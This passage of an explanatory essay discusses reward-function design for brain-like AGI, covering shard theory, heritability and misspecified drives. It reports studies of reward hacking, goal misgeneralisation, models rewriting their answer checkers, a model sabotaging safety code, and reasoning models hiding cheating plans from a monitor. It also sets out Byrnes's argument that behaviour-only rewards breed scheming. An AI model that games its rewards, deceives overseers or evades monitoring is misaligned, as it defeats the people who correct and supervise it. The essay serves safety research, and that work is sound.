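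The smile example also doesn't explain why a smile is rewarding. If it is rewarding from birth, an innate circuit must detect smiles. If it becomes rewarding later, some other reward must have made it so. A smile detector alone would also reward a smiling portrait, and wouldn't explain why people worry about a friend who is ill in another country. *Shard Theory*, a review that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that it resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For example, a child who hears that the juice has gone off may stop wanting it without tasting it again.

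Byrnes agrees with much of shard theory, including the claim that most of what people want is learned. He objects to Pope and Turner calling the innate reward circuitry "crude", and guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. He also thinks "values" is a misleading word for things like a fondness for a particular river, and prefers "desires".

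He is more critical of a related 2023 proposal by Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, that empathy needs no special circuitry. A brain that has learned that its own injuries are bad might react the same way to other people's, because the situations look alike. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Other people's injuries don't hurt the observer, so with enough experience the observer should stop reacting to them. Lasting empathy would therefore need a circuit that keeps producing real rewards and punishments in response to other people's feelings.

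This is a good argument about a learner that keeps updating, but it is less decisive if some associations fade very slowly, as the experiment on learned concern suggests they might. The experiment can't rule out Byrnes's explanation, though, because the participants' social drives could have maintained the new attachment.

### What heritability can settle

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes a different argument against shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values are about 40% heritable, and many moral and religious attitudes are heritable too. Miller argues that a theory with only a few simple innate rewards, much the same in everyone, can't explain this heritability. He also points out that the heritability of behavioural traits tends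 to increase with age. If genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and experience shaped everything else, he would expect heritability to fall with age.

Pope and Turner's side replied that their theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. They roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation. Byrnes, commenting on the same essay, added that a reward function can take years to show its effects. Someone whose innate drives make authoritarian ideas appealing might grow up without hearing any, then be more likely to come across them and adopt them as an adult. He admitted that he didn't know what kind of reward function would have this effect.

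These replies show that values can be heritable without genes encoding political opinions. Genes could affect how strongly people react to disgust or disapproval, or how fast they learn, and those differences could lead to different opinions. But the heritability evidence counts against any version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and learning machinery.

Miller also objects that genes build hearts and retinas without "scanning" the finished organ, so he sees no reason why they couldn't build complex values too. The analogy is weak because every normal heart develops in nearly the same form and place, while a concept such as debt depends on what a person has learned, and some people never learn it. Miller's point that genes can rely on regular features of the world is stronger. Nearly all children meet people, gravity and solid objects, so development can use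 those experiences without the genome storing what children learn from them. Byrnes's predictors also depend on such regularities, since they only work if faces and voices usually come from people.

### Pointing to a concept in a pretrained model

Engineers, unlike genes, can train a world model first, inspect it, and then write the reward. If the model has already learned about people from text or video, it should contain patterns for pain, honesty and welfare that a reward rule could refer to.

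Finding a concept can be fairly simple. Suppose engineers show a model many scenes of people in pain and many similar scenes without pain, and record the activity of three of its units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with pain | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average without pain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

They can then score a new scene by multiplying each unit's activity by its difference in the last row and adding the results. A scene with activities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.64 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.70, while one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.13. The reward function could subtract this score, so the system would come to dislike situations where people are in pain.

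Real models have many thousands of units, but researchers have located specific concepts in them. In 2024, Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that was active when the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in pictures or in text in several languages. When the researchers amplified the pattern, almost all of the model's answers mentioned the bridge. Finding a concept and using it to change behaviour is still easier than basing a reward on it that a capable system will try to maximise.

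Byrnes thinks the reward function needs some access to the learner's internal concepts. *Reward Function Design* (2025) distinguishes rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and its results from rewards that also depend on what the system is thinking. With the first kind, an AI that never lies gets the same reward as one that lies but never gets caught.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes compares three ways to identify emotions in an AGI. Engineers could write the concepts by hand, but he doubts this makes sense, because most of a concept's content lies in its connections to everything else the system knows. They could let the AGI learn about emotions by watching people and then find the relevant patterns, the option he currently favours. Or they could copy the brain and give the AGI human-like emotions, so that a predictor could learn from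 the AGI's own feelings and apply what it learned to other people.

Copying the brain makes it harder to leave out unwanted drives. Byrnes would like to lock the friend-or-enemy setting so that the AGI treats everyone as a friend and never feels spite. But an AGI that lacks an emotion can't learn from its own experience what that emotion is like, and may fail to recognise it in people. He suggests that engineers might have to include some unpleasant emotions at a low level, perhaps only during training, or find another way to teach the AGI about them.

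### What engineers could still misidentify

A pretrained model already contains the concept, but engineers still have to identify it, and their examples may not distinguish it from similar concepts. If everyone in pain in the training scenes was crying, unit 1 might represent crying. The reward would then not respond to a patient who suffers quietly, but it would respond to an actor who cries without being in pain. Better examples would help, but some concepts nearly always occur together. Byrnes expects a predictive model to learn "coming across as honest" more easily than "honesty", because how someone comes across affects what other people do next.

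The concept of a person also has uncertain boundaries. Human social drives sometimes exclude people, such as slaves, and sometimes include teddy bears. Engineers could use modern face and speech recognition instead of crude innate detectors, and Byrnes would tune an AGI's drives to people specifically. He expects animals to benefit indirectly, because people generally want them treated well. Limiting the drives to people is a moral choice as well as a technical one, and anyone who thinks animals matter in their own right would draw the boundary elsewhere.

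Engineers must also separate thinking about something from believing it. A model's pattern for "happy people" may be active when it reads about happy characters in a novel. If the reward depended on that pattern alone, the system could get rewards by imagining happy people. People do this to some extent when they daydream, but a reward meant to improve actual lives has to depend on what the system believes is true.

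Even a correctly chosen link between a concept and its reward may not last, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning. Byrnes considers whether engineers should keep correcting the link. They could continue to supply new labels, but as the world changes, those labels may no longer match what they intended. If they stop, the system's concepts may change until the old link means something else. For example, the system might learn to care about people before anyone can copy a human mind into a computer, and later have to decide whether such a copy is a person. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continuing to update the link, which is roughly what people do.

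## How would errors in the specified drives show up?

If AlphaZero's programmers got the sign of its reward wrong, the program would lose games and they would soon notice. Most mistakes in a reward function would be harder to spot, because a system with the wrong drives can be as capable as one with the right ones.

A specification error is a difference between the drive engineers meant to build and what their reward function actually rewards. Symptoms vary with the error, and some errors have none for a long time.

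| Error | Example | What people would see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drive needed for ability is missing | No curiosity | The system fails to learn | Early |
| Curiosity has the wrong target | Random noise counts as new | The system keeps watching the noise | Early, wherever there is noise |
| A detector responds to the wrong object | A puppet counts as a carer | Attachment to the puppet | When the puppet and the carer are in different places |
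| A detector has rare false triggers | A staged scene counts as helping someone | At first nothing, later high reward and little help | Once the system can find or produce the triggers |
| The reward treats a means as an end | Water counts nearly as much as food | Effort that achieves nothing | When the means stops leading to the end |
| Concern for people is missing | Only profit counts | Nothing, while good behaviour pays | When harming people pays better |
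| The system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward | It runs to the place where the prize used to be | Skilful pursuit of the wrong thing | In a new environment |

The error in the last row is not strictly in the specification, but engineers watching the system could easily mistake it for one.

Errors in curiosity are easy to notice because they damage learning. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a virtual television in a maze and let a curious agent change the channel. Each change brought an unpredictable picture, so the agent could keep collecting its curiosity bonus without exploring. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still found the goal after long training. A brain-like AGI with the same fault might stare at a flickering lamp, and its developers would notice the problem within days.

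A missing concern for people is very hard to notice, because behaving well usually serves the learner's other goals too. For example, a shopkeeper who cares only about money still gives the right change to customers who count it.

A learner may also care about too few things or too many. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries about an AGI that feels about people the way most people feel about bacteria, and about one that gives teddy bears resources that people could have used. We would notice the wasted resources, but we might not notice the indifference. A sympathetic learner may even have a motive to become indifferent. If a person's suffering gives it a negative reward, it can avoid that reward by helping or by no longer treating the person as someone whose feelings matter. Byrnes thinks people often shut others out in this way without realising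 it.

### A detector that is right 99% of the time

Suppose engineers build a detector that gives a reward of 1 when the system has helped someone. Real help occurs in 1 of every 100 states and always triggers the detector, which also fires by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 states. An untrained system that visits 10,000 random states collects about 100 rewards for real help and one by mistake, so 99% of its reward is genuine. If the engineers check the detector on 1,000 random states, they have a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no false triggers.

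Now suppose the system learns to bring these states about deliberately. Real help takes 10 units of effort and the false trigger takes 1, so helping earns 0.1 per unit of effort and the false trigger earns 1. The table shows what happens as a system with 1,000 units of effort shifts them from helping to the false trigger.

| Effort spent on the false trigger | Acts of real help | False triggers | Total reward | Genuine share of reward |
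|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 109 | 91% |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 550 | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Anyone who tracked only the reward would see steady improvement. In the third row, people still get nine-tenths of the help they got before, so they might not complain, even though most of the reward is already false.

A short test could also end before the error is worth exploiting. If finding the trigger takes 500 units of effort, a system with E units available gains by searching only when E − 500 is more than 0.1 × E, or when E is above about 556. A system that runs for years would easily have more than that.

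In this example the error grows with competence, but competence can also make real help easier. If the effort of helping falls from 10 units to 0.5, helping earns 2 per unit of effort, which is more than the false trigger earns. So a more capable system exploits the detector more only if its skill at exploitation improves faster than its skill at the real task. That is a serious worry for work such as caring for people, much of which stays laborious however skilled the carer is.

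### Animals with misdirected drives

Evolution has produced many detectors that work well until the surroundings change. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with brown beer bottles. The bottles' colour and glass bumps make them resemble enormous females. When the researchers put four bottles on open ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour. The males kept trying to mate, even when ants attacked one of them.

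Some animals prefer an exaggerated stimulus to the natural one. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Young animals can also become attached to the wrong object. Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed him instead of a goose, and the chicks in Wood's experiments became attached to a shape on a monitor.

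Other animals can take advantage of such detectors. In 1998, Nick Davies and colleagues put single blackbird chicks, each about the size of a young cuckoo, in reed warbler nests. The warblers brought them less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker played a cuckoo's begging calls, which sound like a whole brood of warblers, the warblers brought as much as they would a cuckoo. People could exploit an AGI's drives in a similar way if they knew what its detectors responded to.

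These cases are good evidence about crude detectors, which a brain-like AGI would probably also have. They understate the risk in one respect, because a capable AGI could search for false triggers or make them, while the beetles did not go looking for bottles. An AGI would understand its situation far better than a beetle does, but that may not help, since people who know that a sweetener contains no sugar still enjoy the taste.

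### How experts write faulty rewards

Engineers usually write a reward function by trying one, watching what the agent does, and adjusting it. In 2023, Serena Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning to do this for a simple simulated animal. It lives on a grid with food in one place and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to spend as little time hungry as possible.

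The experts often tuned their rewards to the learning algorithm they were testing, so the same rewards worked less well with another. They also tended to judge each situation separately, but an agent maximises the total reward. Suppose an expert gives the animal 1 point per step when it has just eaten, 0.6 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is thirsty. If the animal repeatedly eats for 10 steps, walks 10 steps to the water while thirsty, and walks 10 steps back while hungry, it earns 10 + 0 + 6 = 16 points in 30 steps, or 0.53 per step. If it stays beside the water and never eats, it earns close to 0.6 per step. Never eating is therefore the better strategy under this reward, even though the expert ranked the situations correctly.

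Water mattered only because the animal needed it in order to eat. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. In an example they give, even a slight mixture leads to very poor results, judged by what people ultimately want.

These mistakes would carry over to a brain-like AGI fairly directly, because they are in the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Engineers would have to adjust its drives on early prototypes, and a reward tuned to a weak prototype might fail in a stronger system. But treating a means as an end isn't always wrong. In evolutionary terms, hunger and curiosity are only means to having descendants, and they worked well as long as the environment was one where acting on them led to descendants.

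### Do errors get worse with capability?

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave agents deliberately flawed rewards in simulated environments, including traffic control and a video game. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size or training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the intended task.

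Some of the changes were abrupt. In the traffic simulation, the aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was average speed. Above a certain size, networks stopped a car on the slip road so that nobody behind it could join the motorway. This can raise the average speed. If nine cars travel at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average is 90 km/h, compared with 70 km/h if all ten share the road at that speed. Smaller networks hadn't done this, so tests on them didn't reveal the problem.

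Recent results from language models are less consistent. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see and tests they can't. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but all had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that exploitation fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 did more of it on ambiguous problems. It adds that exploitation may have moved to harder tasks rather than become rarer.

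*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports that possibility. In tests of five models on text-based games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty for most models. This fits the detector example, in which a system exploits a false trigger when real success is too hard. None of these comparisons isolates capability, though, because developers also train newer models not to cheat in known ways.

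*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a more closely matched comparison, between two related models that differ in how much reinforcement learning they received. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received more, exploited flaws much more often than DeepSeek-V3. This matters for a brain-like AGI because it would learn what to want mainly through reinforcement.

Variety of experience may matter as well. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training makes a system more likely to come to reason about how to get reward. One explanation is that a habit of working out what earns reward is useful in every task, while most other habits are useful in only a few. A brain-like AGI would have very diverse experience, but we can't tell from a toy model how strong the effect would be.

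### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a figure jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the far right, still avoiding every obstacle. Placing the coin at random in only a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

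AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. They use "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" when a system exploits a flaw in the reward. Engineers can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking by checking what reward the agent received. The CoinRun agent got nothing for reaching the end of a level without the coin, while the traffic network got a high reward for blocking the road.

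Goal misgeneralisation happens because an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its learned estimate of reward, which may be wrong in a new situation. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug that many people refuse to try, though it would be very rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to suit their goals.

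Most people would call these good decisions, but an agent that avoids certain rewards or edits its reward function is hard for a programmer to predict. More experience would normally correct a mistaken estimate, but too late if the agent has already carried out an irreversible plan. The human examples apply closely to brain-like AGI because humans are the kind of learner that engineers would be copying.

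### Punishing lies and punishing being caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes points out that punishing lying amounts to punishing being caught lying if the reward depends only on what overseers can observe. He calls such rewards "behaviorist", after the psychologists who studied outward behaviour and ignored thoughts.

Suppose that under such a rule every lie gains 1 point, and a lie that overseers catch also loses 10. Overseers catch 60% of lies in half of all situations and 2% in the other half. Honesty scores 0. Lying scores an average of 1 − 6 = −5 in the first kind of situation and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. A learner that can't tell the situations apart averages −2.1 for lying, so it learns to be honest. Under the same rule, a learner that can tell them apart might learn to lie only where overseers rarely notice, because that earns more reward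 than always being honest.

Byrnes concludes that behaviour-only rewards, including nearly all those in current AI research, would eventually produce an AGI that schemes, acting cooperatively while looking for chances to escape human control. He doesn't expect normal development to catch this. Developers watch for bad behaviour and then change the training, which has worked because the bad behaviour has been obvious.

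Developers could set up false opportunities to misbehave and punish the AI for taking them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the AI wants. Instead, the AI would learn to judge opportunities more accurately. A prisoner punished for several escape attempts would still leave if the guards were gone and the gate was open.

Others hope that an AI would learn the simpler rule, "be honest", rather than the longer one with an exception. Byrnes replies that existing programs readily learn exceptions that affect their score. In Pac-Man, for example, touching the ghosts is bad except when they turn blue.

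One reader raised a stronger objection, arguing that overseers helped by other AIs only have to be good enough that the system in training can't exploit them systematically. The reader also thought Byrnes was assuming that hostile AIs would be flawless and helpful ones flawed. Byrnes rewrote part of the essay in response and granted that AI assistants might limit how far the system went, but he still thinks the wish to break rules would remain. Similarly, a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to space, and it is much easier to keep the child out of a rocket than to prevent the wish.

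The same reader suggested that misbehaviour that brings a benefit only after years won't develop if training rewards only short tasks. Byrnes answered that people plan far beyond anything they have experienced, and mentioned his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. That is a fair point about a brain-like AGI, but it doesn't show that the AGI would plan to gain power in particular.

Another reader proposed a statistical remedy, in which the reward function subtracts a multiple of its own estimated uncertainty. Suppose an ordinary act of help has an estimated reward of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a strange false trigger has an estimated reward of 3 with an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting five times the uncertainty leaves 0.5 for the help and −2 for the trigger. Byrnes had already objected in his essay that a penalty for unfamiliar situations would also discourage new ideas. The reader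 answered that the system could investigate cautiously until its uncertainty fell. But the remedy fails if the detector is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, as might happen with a very convincing imitation of help.

Byrnes favours rewards that depend on what the system is thinking as well as what it does, as he believes human social drives do. A reader objected that a system could learn to satisfy an imperfect check on its thoughts just as it could with its actions. Byrnes partly agreed, because curiosity depends on an agent's internal predictions, yet he thinks it makes the agent harder to control.

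His argument establishes that behaviour-only rewards can't distinguish honesty from successful deception, but not that every system with such rewards would scheme. That also depends on how often deception is rewarded during training and what else the system has learned. A reader similarly objected that the evidence supported "this might happen" better than "this is doomed".

Human honesty is also less secure than the contrast suggests. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. If fear of that shame is what keeps people honest, an AGI powerful enough never to worry about being caught could stop being honest. But he notices that he also dislikes the idea of lying when nobody would mind, and that he doesn't much mind annoying people by saying something he believes is true. He concludes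 that pride in being honest can survive large differences in power, but only if the drives are set up correctly.

### Under-sculpting and over-sculpting

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a trade-off between exploiting a reward and misunderstanding its purpose. He assumes that a brain-like AGI would update its beliefs and desires separately. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes people's beliefs but not their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. Byrnes calls updating desires "sculpting", because reward gradually shapes what the learner wants.

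An over-sculpted AGI has desires that fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. In the detector example, it would come to want false triggers. An under-sculpted AGI has stopped updating some desires too soon. Its desires may then depend on the order of its early experiences, and it has to apply old concepts to situations nobody foresaw. In these terms, specification gaming results from updates that make desires worse, and goal misgeneralisation from updates that never happened.

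Byrnes thinks stopping all the updates at a fixed time is too crude, since it helps only if the AGI learns the intended desire before it learns the loophole. For honesty, he expects the opposite order, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

A more selective method would stop certain updates in certain situations. Byrnes suggests that human compassion does this. In his account, the predictors that recognise other people's feelings learn only when people are present, so someone doesn't gradually stop caring about a friend who has moved away. He says he wouldn't press a button that destroyed a planet of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. An AGI with behaviour-only rewards wouldn't find that thought unpleasant.

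One reader estimated that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing, and objected that most people behave well because they depend on others and because society punishes those it catches. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only as proof that kindness is possible. Another reader objected that the two terms suggest a safe middle, when a system could have both problems at once, for example by exploiting false triggers for "help" while applying an outdated idea of who counts as a person.

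A third reader saw the reward function as a starting point and wanted to teach an AGI the way parents teach a child. Byrnes accepts that upbringing matters but thinks no upbringing could make up for a sufficiently bad reward function. He also notes that once an AGI is working in the real world, its programmers no longer control what it experiences.

In 2026 Byrnes wrote that he stood by this account but had been wrong to generalize from it and associate under-sculpting with kindness. Pausing updates by itself produces things like phobias and excessive caution. He would refuse to press the button because his reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy, so the important thing is to connect the reward to the right belief.

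### What language models learn from exploiting rewards

The same flawed reward can lead to very different behaviour in different models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model could also change the program that checked its answer. The study rewarded models for passing the check and separately measured whether they had solved the problem.

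Of eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, several began to cheat within about 100 steps, and one eventually cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B still didn't cheat. Models that learned to cheat often became worse at solving the problem honestly, and the cheating carried over to other programming tasks.

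A good result in one system doesn't show that its reward function is sound. Six models had the same flaw in their reward functions as the two that cheated, but their behaviour didn't reveal it. A brain-like AGI might see its first example of cheating years after its developers finished testing.

A learner that exploits its reward on one task can also start to behave differently on others. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real programming environments where cheating worked. After it learned to cheat, it began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users in tests and, in 12% of trials, try to sabotage code for safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

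In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated as much as before, but most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned, probably from human writing, to associate cheating with being a bad character. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch might not make the same connection, so these results are weak evidence that its misbehaviour would spread in this way. But such an AGI would also lack the examples of decent behaviour that language models get from human writing.

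A brain-like AGI would keep its memories, which could make exploitation more persistent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that models that remembered earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

### What would testing catch?

Engineers could remove one drive at a time and train the system again to see which drives its abilities depend on. For example, a system without curiosity would learn less. But removing a working drive for compassion might not affect any test score, so engineers could discard the drive they most needed. Removing drives one at a time can also miss drives that compensate for one another. A system with 10 drives has 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and each test would require training a new system from scratch.

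Tracking a learner as it develops can reveal an error before it becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model with an incomplete set of tests as its reward and withheld a complete set. By the end, the model's score on the incomplete tests had risen to 0.86, which on its own would have suggested that training was going well. Its score on the complete tests rose to 0.49 at around step 100, then fell to 0.12.

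The researchers also periodically showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its task, whether the tests would accept it, and why those answers might differ. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the test results, and then at explaining the tests' weaknesses. All three abilities improved before cheating became frequent, and they predicted later cheating even when the model still rarely cheated. In one example, the model solved a problem honestly at step 20. At step 40 it used a trick and seemed to judge the answer correct. By step 140 it judged that the trick didn't solve the problem but submitted it anyway.

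This kind of monitoring is promising, but a model that understands the tests doesn't necessarily have a bad motive, because an honest programmer also needs to know what tests will accept. When Beigi and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it cheated less but could still identify weaknesses in the tests. It soon cheated again when they restored the flawed reward. They also had a complete set of tests to compare against, which nobody has for human welfare.

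Changing the environment can separate things that normally occur together. Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agent had learned to head for the end of the level. A similar test for an AGI might offer it a way to earn praise without helping anyone. Such tests find only the confusions that engineers think to look for. They also can't safely reproduce the situation that matters most, in which the system has real power over people. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to recognise most artificial situations as artificial.

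Fixing each flaw that a test reveals may not be enough either. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to get good outcomes in 72 simulated systems of rules. For 32 of these, they used real regulations and removed the later amendments that had closed loopholes. The model found 61% of these loopholes without being asked to look for any. The best method without training found 54% in the same number of attempts. Whenever the researchers closed a loophole, the search moved to subtler ones.

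The model's training data may have described some of these loopholes, and its instructions listed each one the researchers had closed, which could have pointed it towards others. The result is therefore better evidence that closing one loophole shifts exploitation to others than that training alone creates exploitation. It still suggests that engineers who fix a reward function one mistake at a time shouldn't expect to fix them all.

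Inspecting what a system has learned could distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. Beigi and colleagues found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to its judgements about the tests. Suppressing those patterns reduced cheating and left most of the model's programming ability intact. Inspectors of a brain-like AGI would first have to identify the right concepts, which is as hard for them as it is for engineers writing a reward.

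Inspection also becomes less reliable if engineers use its results to reward the system. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read a reasoning model's written thoughts, which often contained plans to cheat. When they penalised the reasoning model for such thoughts, many of the plans disappeared from its writing, but it continued to cheat. Byrnes's preferred rewards depend on a system's thoughts, so they could make those thoughts less reliable as evidence for inspectors.

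A lack of concern for people is especially hard to find by inspection, because it needn't involve a suspicious plan or hidden goal. Inspectors would have to look for concern itself and show that it affects decisions when being kind means giving something up and nobody is watching. Evidence that the system understands suffering would not be enough, since sociopaths can understand it too.
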